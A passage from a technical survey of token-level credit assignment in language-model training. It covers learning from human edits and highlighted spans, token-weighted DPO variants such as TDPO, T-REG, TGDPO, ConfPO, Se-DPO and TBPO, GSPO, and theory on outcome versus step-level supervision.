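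The last method keeps all three trained models and gradually favors the one whose outputs need the least editing. It was never more than 0.09 behind the best method, which is the main practical argument for combining the signals. The method uses the amount of editing only to choose between models, and the researchers didn't test reinforcement learning to reduce it.

Real users' edits can improve a product, but they need filtering. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected the code that Tencent developers left in their files after seeing an AI suggestion, used another model to trim it and remove faulty examples, then trained on 50,000 of the results. Over five months of refinement, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The training used only the final code, with equal weight on every token, so the results don't show whether contrasting that code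 with the rejected suggestion would help. *Echo* also warns that some edits are temporary "compromise" solutions rather than good code.

Paid editors bring other problems. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback on responses and had different people edit 14,461 responses based on that feedback. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and made changes they personally preferred. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers excluded responses that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, which needed no editing, or not helpful at all, which needed a complete rewrite. When they trained a model to edit responses using SFT, it often copied the original unchanged. They suspect that weighting every token equally encouraged this, because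 most words in a human edit come from the original.

For creative writing, where there is no answer key, researchers have used expert editors. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trains reward models for writing quality on 1,282 AI drafts and their expert-edited versions, treating each edited version as preferred to its draft.

### Highlighting errors by type

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to highlight errors in answers to factual questions. When two workers annotated the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence or part of a sentence contained one.

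The researchers therefore recorded irrelevance, repetition and incoherence for parts of sentences, factual errors for whole sentences, and missing information for the whole response. A separate reward model learned to detect each of these three categories, and PPO applied the rewards at the end of the relevant part, sentence or response. The sentence "It opened in 1899 in Paris" would receive a factual reward of −1 at its last token, which would not show that the year was wrong.

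Marking the errors in a response took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole responses, while writing an answer from scratch took about 15. Workers also agreed more on each type of error than on which response was better overall. It was less clear whether training on this feedback produced a better model. Judges preferred that model's answers in 30.5% of cases and those of a model trained on ordinary preferences in 24.5%, with the rest tied. With 200 questions, a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time if the models were equally good. The result for missing information was stronger, with judges favoring the model trained on marked errors in 19.5% of cases and the other model in 9.5%.

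### From highlights to chains of rewrites

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) combines highlighting with revision by a model. GPT-4.1 wrote difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave two answers to each question, with the source document in its prompt. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer.

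The final dataset has 277 responses with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones. The highlights total about 115,000 words, an average of roughly 79 each, so many of them must cover whole passages, which is much less precise than marking a detail such as a single year.

Llama then rewrote each response one disliked span at a time, using the annotator's reasons. If an annotator had disliked both the year and the city in "It opened in 1899 in Lyon", the chain could be:

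1. It opened in 1899 in Lyon.
2. It opened in 1889 in Lyon.
3. It opened in 1889 in Paris.

Pairing each version with the next gives two stepwise pairs, and pairing the first with the last gives one full-rewrite pair. In both cases the loss compares whole responses, so the highlights affect how the two responses differ but are never used as token weights. The researchers tried several losses and kept the ones that did best on validation data: DPO for ordinary preferences and a version of APO for every kind of rewrite.

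They compared the resulting models using Elo, a rating system from chess. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The intervals show the 95% range for each model's difference from the best one, as judged by people.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from best | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
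| SFT on full rewrites | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preferences | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit in each chain | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise pairs | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 |

The model trained on all stepwise pairs leads the one trained on ordinary preferences by 169 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 73%. The human evidence for this lead is weak, because people made only 263 comparisons across all the models and the lead's interval comes within four points of zero. The lead was larger and clearer in the 2,898 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

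There is no comparable evidence that small steps are better than full rewrites. The 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 53%, and the interval includes zero for both kinds of judge. The sample of 277 stepwise pairs also did about as well as all 1,303. Training on only the first edit in each chain did much worse according to GPT-4, even though those pairs also changed one span at a time. The paper describes the edits as running from left to right, so the first ones may mostly concern the beginnings of responses. They also leave most of the disliked text in place.

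The comparison with ordinary preferences isn't entirely fair, because the models trained on rewrites first went through SFT on the fully revised responses and the ordinary-preference model didn't. SFT alone didn't improve the base model, which suggests that the missing stage can't explain the whole gap. But Berger and colleagues found that SFT can make later preference training more effective, so it may explain part of it. Giving the ordinary-preference model the same SFT stage would show how much. Even then, the models trained on rewrites would have the advantage of learning from better text, since ordinary preferences only rank two answers that Llama had already written.

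DPO training on stepwise pairs sometimes collapsed. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since neighboring versions share so much text. CH-Wang and colleagues add that a version halfway through the chain may be worse than the one before it if the style or aims have become inconsistent, which would make the preference label wrong.

Highlighting added little to the annotation time. Highlighting and choosing took 455 seconds per pair of responses, 9% more than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. Annotators had to read the question and both long answers in either case. The researchers calculate that the full procedure produces about ten training pairs in the time that ordinary comparison produces one. They warn against relying on this count, and the similar results from 277 and 1,303 pairs support their caution.

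### When a mark is reliable enough to train on

CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators work on the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (Fleiss' κ of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. The researchers argue that low span agreement doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had to mark every fault and each might have accepted the others' marks. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask the annotators to check one another's marks.

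If they are right, treating unmarked text as good is risky. Suppose a method gives marked words a weight of −0.5 and unmarked words +0.5, as Kreutzer and colleagues did. If seven out of ten readers mark the wrong year, "1899", its average weight is −0.2, which is weaker than −0.5 but still negative. If only three mark it, the average is +0.2, and training reinforces the error. Giving unmarked words a weight of zero avoids this, because the average with three marks is then −0.15. Rewriting only the disliked spans also avoids labeling unmarked text as good, although a response-level loss still affects that text.

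In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people marking translations agreed more on major errors than on minor ones. Their marks matched with an F1 score of 0.45 when overlapping spans counted as a match, where 1 means complete agreement. The score was only 0.20 for missing spans, which people in Kreutzer and colleagues' study couldn't mark at all.

Agreement may also improve when people don't have to decide where a span begins and ends. For *SpanUQ* (2026), people had to use a reference to judge whether each of 2,000 preselected spans was factually correct. They agreed with an automatic system 89.4% of the time, with a κ of 0.62. Each span had only one human judge, so these figures measure agreement between people and a machine, but they show that judgements about individual spans can be fairly consistent when the question is narrow.

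Marking parts of a response is reliable enough for training when the fault is visible in the text, the annotator has a specific standard to apply, and the method doesn't depend on exactly where each mark starts and ends. A false date or an invented quotation usually meets these conditions if the annotator can check a source. For these faults, labelling the whole sentence is safer than weighting each word, unless annotators agree on which words to mark. Faults such as a missing warning or poor overall structure need an edit or a judgement of the whole response. For matters of taste, one person's highlights can guide a rewrite for that person, but they are weak evidence of what other readers would want.

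## How can preference optimisation weight tokens without edits or marks?

Most preference data contain neither edits nor highlighted spans, only two separately written responses and a label for the better one. To weight tokens unequally, researchers have to infer the weights from something else, usually the probabilities that language models assign. Many of their methods are variations on one loss. Let r_t stand for a token's implicit reward, β log [π / π_ref]. Then

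loss = −log σ(Σ_t a_t r_t(chosen) − Σ_t b_t r_t(rejected))

If the token weights a_t (chosen response) and b_t (rejected response) are all 1, the method is DPO. If they vary but stay fixed during an update, training pushes each chosen token up with weight βc × a_t and each rejected token down with weight βc × b_t. Here c is DPO's usual factor, which shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair. The weights are normally zero or positive, so the response label still determines the direction of each push, and the method changes only the size.

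### Measuring drift at each token

An early method, TDPO, kept DPO's equal weights but added a measure of drift at each position. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

K_t = Σ_v π_ref(v) log [π_ref(v) / π(v)]

The sum covers every token v that could come next. The first version of TDPO adds βK_t to each r_t in the DPO loss. This adjustment measures each token against the reference model's average choice. In an earlier example, two years had actual rewards of 1 and −1 but implicit rewards of 0.57 and −1.43. K_t is 0.43 at that position, and adding it to both implicit rewards recovers 1 and −1.

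TDPO's correction for each token, K_t, depends only on the text before that token. If the chosen response is "It opened in 1889 in Paris" and the rejected one is "It opened in 1899 in Paris", both years get the same correction. The corrections cancel at the first four words and make a difference only at "in Paris", so TDPO controls drift but doesn't identify the wrong year.

Zeng and colleagues found that the first version of TDPO tended to increase drift on the chosen response. In the second version, only the rejected response's drift affects the gradient, and a constant scales the whole correction. With Pythia 2.8B and a dialogue dataset, this version reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and the model's answers were also more varied. In later tests on newer models, TDPO's results ranged from worse than DPO to clearly better.

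### Guidance from prompts or an earlier model

T-REG compares how likely a model finds the same token under two prompts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, show the model a question and a response, and ask it to rewrite the response with few changes. One prompt asks for a more helpful, correct, coherent and concise version, and the other asks for the opposite. The model doesn't actually write either version. It only computes the probability of each original token under each prompt, p_better and p_worse, which gives the token reward

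g_t = p_better / (p_better + p_worse) − 0.5

If "1899" has a probability of 0.1 under the first prompt and 0.4 under the second, its reward is −0.3. Zhou and colleagues add a second loss to DPO that makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. Combining the two gradients gives the weights a_t = 1 + αg_t and b_t = 1 − αg_t. They tried values of α up to 0.5, so the weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25.

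This signal depends on what the model has already learned. If the model has wrongly learned that the tower opened in 1899, it may give that year a probability of 0.9 when prompted for a correct version and 0.3 when prompted for an incorrect one. The reward is then +0.25, which weakens the penalty on the error.

T-REG raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% with DPO to 50.8%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard from 35.9% to 40.3%. Both benchmarks use a judge model to compare answers with a baseline's. Much of the gain depended on multiplying each pair's added loss by c. Without that factor, the scores were 48.0% and 35.1%, even though the token rewards were the same. Zhou and colleagues show three responses in which T-REG's implicit rewards are more accurate than DPO's, but acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of token-level accuracy.

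*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights, 1 + αg_t and 1 − αg_t, but takes g_t from the implicit rewards of an earlier DPO model. It puts the weights inside the DPO loss, so they also affect c. A chosen token that the earlier model learned to avoid gets a weight below 1. A positive weight still raises the token's probability, only less strongly, although the paper describes this as gradually lowering it.

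The derivation also leaves out TGDPO's normalising constants. DPO's constant cancels, but TGDPO has a separate one for each partial text, and these don't cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop them because they don't change the direction of the update for any one pair, but they do change how much each pair counts. If the implicit rewards are tied and the missing constants favour the chosen response by 2, c should be 0.12 instead of 0.5.

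With preference labels from PairRM, a reward model, TGDPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 41.7% to 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.4% to 34.3% on Arena-Hard. Token weights under the published formula seem to vary too little to explain these gains. With the reported settings of α = 0.5 and β = 0.01 in g_t, a chosen token that the earlier model had made ten times as likely would get a weight of only 1.012. The code may scale the rewards differently, or another training setting may have helped.

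Zhu and colleagues tested TGDPO with guidance from two DPO models, whose AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 34.8% and 41.7%. TGDPO scored 42.8% with the weaker model and 43.9% with the stronger one. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact weights matter little. The source of guidance mattered more when they started from a model with no preference training. Guidance from DPO gave a win rate of 12.8%, while guidance from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response, gave 26.9%. DPO alone scored 9.9%, and SimPO alone scored 16.4%.

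### Training only on less likely tokens

ConfPO builds on SimPO but ignores more than half of the tokens. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, keep a token only if the model in training gives it a probability no higher than the average for that response. If S is the set of tokens kept and |S| is their number, the response's reward is

R(y) = (β / |S|) Σ_(t in S) log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

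The loss then compares the rewards of the two responses, as SimPO's does.

Suppose the six words of "It opened in 1899 in Paris" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.62, so ConfPO keeps "It", "opened" and "1899". It drops "in Paris", so those correct words aren't penalised by accident. But if the model gave the wrong year a probability of 0.8, the average would be 0.72 and ConfPO would drop "1899" too. FIGA, which learns from edits, does nearly the opposite and penalises a bad token only if its probability is above about 0.55.

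Yoon and colleagues chose this rule because less likely tokens have larger gradients. They used SimPO to train one model on all tokens, one on the more likely tokens, and one on the less likely tokens. All three learned to rank the training pairs using the tokens they were given, but training on the more likely tokens brought little or no improvement in AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Training on the less likely tokens gave better results than training on all tokens.

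However, a large gradient doesn't show that a token affected the judge's preference. As with DPO, unlikely tokens get larger gradients whether or not they affect quality. ConfPO also divides by the number of tokens it keeps instead of the full length, which roughly doubles the weight of each remaining token.

### Updating weights during training

The tokens with the largest implicit rewards change as DPO training proceeds. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed Se-DPO, published in August 2026, to recalculate the weights at every step. They treat each r_t as the token's true reward plus random noise with variance v_t. For a given amount of total signal, the weights that minimise the noise are

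a_t ∝ |true reward of token t| / v_t

The same rule sets b_t in the rejected response. If the year has a true reward of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and "opened" has a reward of 0.5 and a variance of 4, the year should get eight times the weight of "opened".

The true reward and the noise are both unknown, so Zhao and colleagues substitute the size of the current implicit reward for the true reward and the reference model's entropy for the noise. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero if the model is certain. A neural network with 65 parameters converts the two numbers into a weight, and the program scales the weights to average 1 in each response. The first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO because all implicit rewards start near zero.

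The preference loss also trains the small network, so the network learns weights that make the training pairs easier to rank. It may not give the most weight to the tokens that a judge would consider important. The network also receives only the size of each implicit reward, not its sign, so its weights can conflict with TGDPO's. Suppose the chosen response is better overall but contains a wrong date that the model has learned to avoid. TGDPO pushes the date's probability up less, while Se-DPO may push it up more.

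Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were mixed. With labels from ArmoRM, another reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 36.2% to 43.3%. But the score on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, fell from 8.2 to 6.9, below the 7.9 the model scored before any preference training. With PairRM labels, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.4. That model scored above 9 for writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics.

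The decline may not reflect a general loss of technical ability, because Arena-Hard also includes many difficult technical questions. MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Se-DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 7.9 to 8.3, but that experiment trained only a small set of added parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also tested fixed weights, which barely improved on DPO. With ArmoRM labels, fixed weights scored 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, 38.3% on Arena-Hard and 8.1 on MT-Bench. They conclude that weights need to change as the model learns. But they fixed these weights after only 4% of training, when the implicit rewards were still unreliable. TGDPO, which takes its rewards from a fully trained DPO model, did better, with win rates of 42.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 40.5% on Arena-Hard. The comparison shows only that weights fixed early in training work poorly.

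### Comparing tokens in different contexts

The methods above start from a preference between whole responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, instead assume a preference at every position. Their method, TBPO, compares the first token of the chosen response with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, and so on. The difficulty is easy to see if the rejected response is "The tower in Paris opened in 1899":

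| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | It | opened | in | 1889 | in | Paris | |
| Rejected | The | tower | in | Paris | opened | in | 1899 |

"It" and "The" are alternatives because either could begin the answer. At the fourth position, "1889" follows "It opened in" and "Paris" follows "The tower in", so the two tokens are not alternatives and choosing between them makes no sense. TBPO also stops at the length of the shorter response, so in this example it never reaches "1899", the only error.

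Nguyen and colleagues address the difference in context with a state weight, w_t. They write the probability that the chosen token is better as

P_t = σ(r_t(chosen) − r_t(rejected) − β log w_t)

where w_t = Z(rejected text so far) / Z(chosen text so far)

Z is larger when the text so far indicates a higher reward. Suppose β is 1, the two tokens have equal implicit rewards, and the chosen text is already ahead by 2 on a log scale. Then log w_t is −2 and P_t rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the loss is simply the average of −log P_t, the push on the two tokens falls from 0.5β to 0.12β, because the earlier text already explains much of the preference.

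Computing Z exactly would be impractical, so one version, TBPO-Q, trains a small extra network to estimate it. The other, TBPO-A, scores tokens by their advantage, which removes Z but introduces TDPO's K_t. Like TDPO, it therefore compares r_t + βK_t for the two tokens, but it applies σ at each position instead of once to the totals. Each position then has its own version of c, so training can stop adjusting some tokens while it continues to correct others.

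The state weight makes it reasonable to compare how much each token helped its own response, but the response label doesn't show which token helped more. A chosen response may begin with a clumsy sentence and win because of a correct date near the end. TBPO would then treat the clumsy opening as better than its counterpart in the rejected response.

TBPO's way of combining token preferences is also hard to reconcile with a response label. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability of preferring a partial response as the product of the token preferences so far. If both responses begin "It opened in", each of those three comparisons is a tie with a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.125. The probability of preferring the response with the correct year can't exceed that, however important the year is. In the usual model, which adds up token rewards before applying σ, identical words have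 no effect.

Nguyen and colleagues respond that they compare progressively longer partial responses instead of assigning a win or loss to isolated tokens. They want to encourage good reasoning from the start and call the model a surrogate. Their approach is most plausible for problems where an early mistake spoils everything that follows. They also prove that their loss can recover the best policy, but the proof assumes that the token-by-token preference model is correct. The win-or-loss label is at best noisy evidence that a token in a better response is more likely to be good, which isn't enough to justify that assumption.

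TBPO still performed well. The table shows average scores for Llama 3 8B on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Method | Adjusts for the text so far | Applies σ at each position | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 66.2 |
| TDPO | Yes | No | 67.9 |
| TBPO with w_t = 1 | No | Yes | 68.4 |
| TBPO-A | Yes | Yes | 70.5 |

The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.5 points for each average, so the gap between DPO and TBPO-A is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. TBPO also uses a different loss function from DPO, but a response-level method with a loss from the same family scored only 65.7. Both of TBPO's main changes therefore seem to help, although their theoretical basis is weak. The gain was smaller on Mistral 7B, where the average rose from 59.3 with DPO to 60.7 with TBPO-A and 61.0 with TBPO-Q.

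### Are uncertain tokens informative or noisy?

ConfPO trains on tokens that the model finds unlikely. Se-DPO's theory gives less weight to tokens at positions where the reference model is uncertain. These rules often conflict, but a token's probability and a position's entropy are different things. Suppose a response's average token probability is 0.6:

| Token | Its probability | Entropy at its position | ConfPO | Se-DPO's theory |
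|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 equally likely opening words | 0.05 | 3.0 | Keeps it | Treats it as noisy |
| "1899" where the model expects "1889" | 0.02 | 0.23 | Keeps it | Treats it as reliable |
| "1889" in the same place | 0.95 | 0.23 | Drops it | Treats it as reliable, but usually expects a small reward |

The rules weight the surprising year similarly but the opening word differently. Part of the difference comes from how each team measured its signal. Yoon and colleagues used the size of the gradient, which is larger for unlikely tokens. Zhao and colleagues estimated noise from how much a token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training. That variation also includes real learning, because a reward that rises steadily as the model learns a preference has high variance too.

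The two studies may therefore have measured much the same thing. Probabilities have more room to change where a model is uncertain, which one team treats as a learning signal and the other as a reason for caution. A combined method could give more weight to unlikely tokens where the model was confident in a different token, and less weight to tokens with many equally good alternatives. Se-DPO's network could learn a similar weighting, since it doesn't have to follow the theoretical formula. Dividing the size of the implicit reward by the entropy didn't consistently work better than using either one alone.

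Neither study checked its weights against human marks or careful edits. One could do this with pairs of responses that differ by one known error, counting how often each method gives that error a high weight. ConfPO would probably do well when the model gave the error a low probability and badly when the model was confident in it.

### Could length or tuning explain the gains?

The table compares results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the two benchmarks that most of these teams used. Each cell gives the baseline's win rate followed by the new method's. The baseline is DPO for every method except ConfPO, which is compared with SimPO. ConfPO also used PairRM labels, while the others used ArmoRM labels.

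| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO, tested by Zhu and colleagues | 40.8 → 41.3 | | 36.2 → 36.7 |
| TDPO's second version, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 46.0 → 40.2 | 47.0 → 43.2 | 35.9 → 34.0 |
| T-REG | 46.0 → 51.1 | 47.0 → 50.8 | 35.9 → 40.3 |
| TGDPO | 40.8 → 42.5 | 38.2 → 40.1 | 36.2 → 40.5 |
| ConfPO | 44.4 → 45.0 | 48.8 → 49.1 | 32.6 → 32.8 |
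| Se-DPO | 40.8 → 50.6 | 38.2 → 47.4 | 36.2 → 43.3 |

Longer answers explain much of one ConfPO gain that isn't in the table. On a Llama 3 model without Meta's instruction training, ConfPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.7% to 32.7%, but its answers were 52% longer than SimPO's, and the length-controlled win rate rose only from 27.0% to 28.3%. On the comparable Mistral model, answer length hardly changed and the length-controlled rate still rose from 27.1% to 28.9%. The Arena-Hard results don't clarify the role of length, because the paper lists the same answer length and confidence interval for all four ConfPO models, probably by mistake.

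Se-DPO's answers were 21% longer than DPO's, but controlling for length reduced its lead only from 9.8 to 9.2 points. Length also can't easily explain TBPO's results. Its answers were shorter than those of the other methods in dialogue and summarisation tests, and most of its six general tests don't reward long answers.

Tuning and evaluation are more serious concerns. Zhu and colleagues raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.8% to 41.7% just by changing β from 0.1 to 0.01. That gain is larger than TGDPO's improvement over the better-tuned DPO. For ConfPO, Yoon and colleagues searched over β and another setting, but retrained SimPO with the settings from the original SimPO paper. Se-DPO's baseline scores for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO match Zhu and colleagues' to the last decimal place, which suggests Zhao and colleagues reused those results.

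Scores for the same model or method also vary between papers. Before preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 25.3% in Zhou and colleagues' paper, 30.6% in Zhu and colleagues' and 32.2% in Yoon and colleagues'. The length-controlled win rate for DPO with ArmoRM labels is 47.0% in the T-REG paper and 38.2% in the Se-DPO paper. Se-DPO's 47.4% is almost the same as ordinary DPO's score in the T-REG paper. Differences in training data, generation settings or judging could explain this variation, so comparisons between rows are unreliable.

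A useful test would assign the weights to tokens at random while keeping the data, settings and overall distribution of weights the same. ConfPO came closest, with a comparison that kept the same proportion of tokens but chose them at random. Random selection gave length-controlled win rates of 23.3% on Mistral and 24.0% on Llama 3, lower than both ConfPO's own selection (28.9% and 28.3%) and using every token (27.1% and 27.0%). This is good evidence that the choice of tokens affects the result, but it doesn't show that ConfPO keeps the tokens that determined the judge's preference.

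## In reinforcement learning, does dividing the reward among tokens or sentences help?

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a correct word that happens to be in a rejected response may never appear in a chosen one. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses, so mistaken penalties on correct words tend to average out. This makes a response-level signal harder to improve on in reinforcement learning than in DPO.

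### Why one reward per response can work

Reinforcement learning tries to raise J, the average reward R(y) over the responses the model would write. The gradient of J is

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)] = E[Σ_t R(y) ∇log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)]

where E means the average over sampled responses. The two forms are equal because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Every token's gradient has the same multiplier, R(y), and the average still points in exactly the right direction. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, doesn't change this as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response. Giving every token the same advantage is therefore unbiased.

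A single reward for the whole response also gives a noisy gradient. Suppose a response involves 100 two-way choices, each with a probability of 0.5. One is the year, and the other 99 are choices of wording that don't affect the reward. The reward is 1 for the right year and 0 for the wrong one, and the baseline is 0.5. Whether the response gets the year right (an advantage of +0.5) or wrong (−0.5), the update raises the right year's logit by 0.25 per unit of step size. Each wording choice gets a push of the same size in a random direction. Together, the 99 random pushes are about ten times as large as the useful one (0.25 × √99, or about 2.5). Averaging over n responses divides the noise by √n, so it takes 99 responses to make the noise as small as the signal.

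In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues accept this noise and treat the whole response as one action. The reward exists only for complete responses, so they see little to gain from modelling partial ones, and a model that already writes well produces less noise than one trained from scratch. They drop PPO's value function and use the much older and simpler REINFORCE algorithm. Their preferred version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), calculates a response's advantage by taking its reward and subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. They reported better results with RLOO than with PPO or DPO.

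In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) got a more mixed result when they trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions. PPO reached an average reward-model score of 1.46 and RLOO reached −0.08. But when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from, RLOO won 36.0% of comparisons and lost 30.5%, while PPO won 33.5% and lost 31.5%.

### The unit of the reward and the unit of the ratio

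Training often takes several steps on the same batch of responses, so the model soon differs from the version that generated them. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. They also clip the ratio, so if the upper limit is 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2.

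Zheng and colleagues introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) in 2025. It keeps GRPO's single advantage per response but also uses a single ratio per response:

s(y) = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/T)

Here T is the number of tokens, so s(y) is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose training has made "1889" 1.5 times as likely in "It opened in 1889 in Paris" and left the other five words unchanged. GRPO clips the year, the only word that matters, and continues to train on the rest. GSPO gives all six words a ratio of 1.07 and either keeps or clips the whole response. Zheng and colleagues argue that the ratio should cover the same unit as the reward, which is the whole response. A ratio based on one sampled token is a poor correction, and its noise builds up over long responses.

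This is an argument against token-level ratios. It doesn't settle whether rewards should vary by token, and GSPO has a variant that allows a different advantage for each token.

| Method | Unit of the advantage | Unit of the importance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Response | Token |
| GSPO | Response | Response |
| GSPO, token variant | Token | Response |
| PPO | Token | Token |

### What theory says about having only one label

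Outcome supervision uses a single label for the final result, while process supervision uses a label for each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels when both used the same solutions to mathematics problems. The step labels came from a larger reward model. The experiment didn't test whether reward models trained on step labels would also train better policies.

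Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome labels are fundamentally harder to learn from. They start with a fixed set of trajectories, or sequences of steps, and know only the total reward of each. They find the step-by-step reward function whose sums best match the totals, then use it to fill in the missing step rewards. For any policy, the resulting error in its estimated value is at most about

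H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy takes any action in any state more often than the policy that collected the data.

The result is surprising because errors in different steps could cancel in the total. The proof relies on different trajectories passing through the same state. Suppose two openings lead to the same state and two endings follow it, giving four combinations. If the estimated totals are right for all four, the two openings must have the same error and the two endings must have the opposite one. These errors don't change which opening or ending looks better.

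For a language model, however, the state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for tokens, C essentially becomes the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of a complete response. If training makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, that ratio is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and the error bound grows by a factor of 117. The standard guarantees for step labels depend on the same C, so they have the same problem. In this theory, outcome labels are still not much worse than step labels, but both guarantees may be too weak to be useful for text.

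The theorem also applies only to data collected in advance, assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, and ignores factors that grow as a power of H, the number of steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how large those factors are. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner that sees only total rewards needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case, while the known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². For a 500-step problem, the extra factor is 500. Their hardest case has two actions per step and no uncertainty about what each action leads to, so this factor comes entirely from adding up the rewards. Learning from preferences between trajectories has the same dependence on H, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

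A learner can need far more trajectories when the reward isn't a sum over steps. Ren and Xie prove that it may need on the order of 2^H trajectories if a trajectory of H steps earns 1 only when every step succeeds. With 20 two-way choices made at random, only about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the failures don't show which step went wrong. A proof or a computer program is closer to this case than a chat answer, where one wrong date lowers the score without making the rest worthless. A pretrained model does much better than random choice, so it would need fewer trajectories in practice.

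Letting the learner collect its own data doesn't always help. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a few well-chosen distributions can cover everything the candidate policies do. But they also show that a single label can be inadequate even when responses are short. In a two-step problem they construct, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on, but only with the square of that number if each step gets its own reward.

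Some methods turn outcomes into step rewards by estimating the expected final reward after each step. Jia and colleagues prove that this works with advantages, which measure how much each step changes the expected reward, but can fail with the raw values. Suppose the usual policy always opens with A, which leads to a final reward of 0.9. Opening with B could lead to a reward of 1, but the usual policy would continue badly from there and earn 0. The values along path A are 0.9 and 0.9, which sum to 1.8, while those along the best version of path B are 0 and 1, which sum to 1. A learner that adds up values therefore chooses A, although B is better. The advantages are 0 and 0 along A, and −0.9 and +1 along B, so their sums are 0 and 0.1, which favors B. Adding up values fails here because it counts the same expected reward more than once.

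### RED: the change in score after each word

RED, short for reward redistribution, also uses changes. It takes an ordinary reward model and scores the response after each token. The token's reward is the difference from the previous score:

r_t = R(x, y_1 … y_t) − R(x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

The example in the table is "It opened in 1899 in Paris", where the correct year is 1889. The scores are invented, and the prompt alone scores 0.

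| | It | opened | in | 1899 | in | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| RED reward | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.1 |
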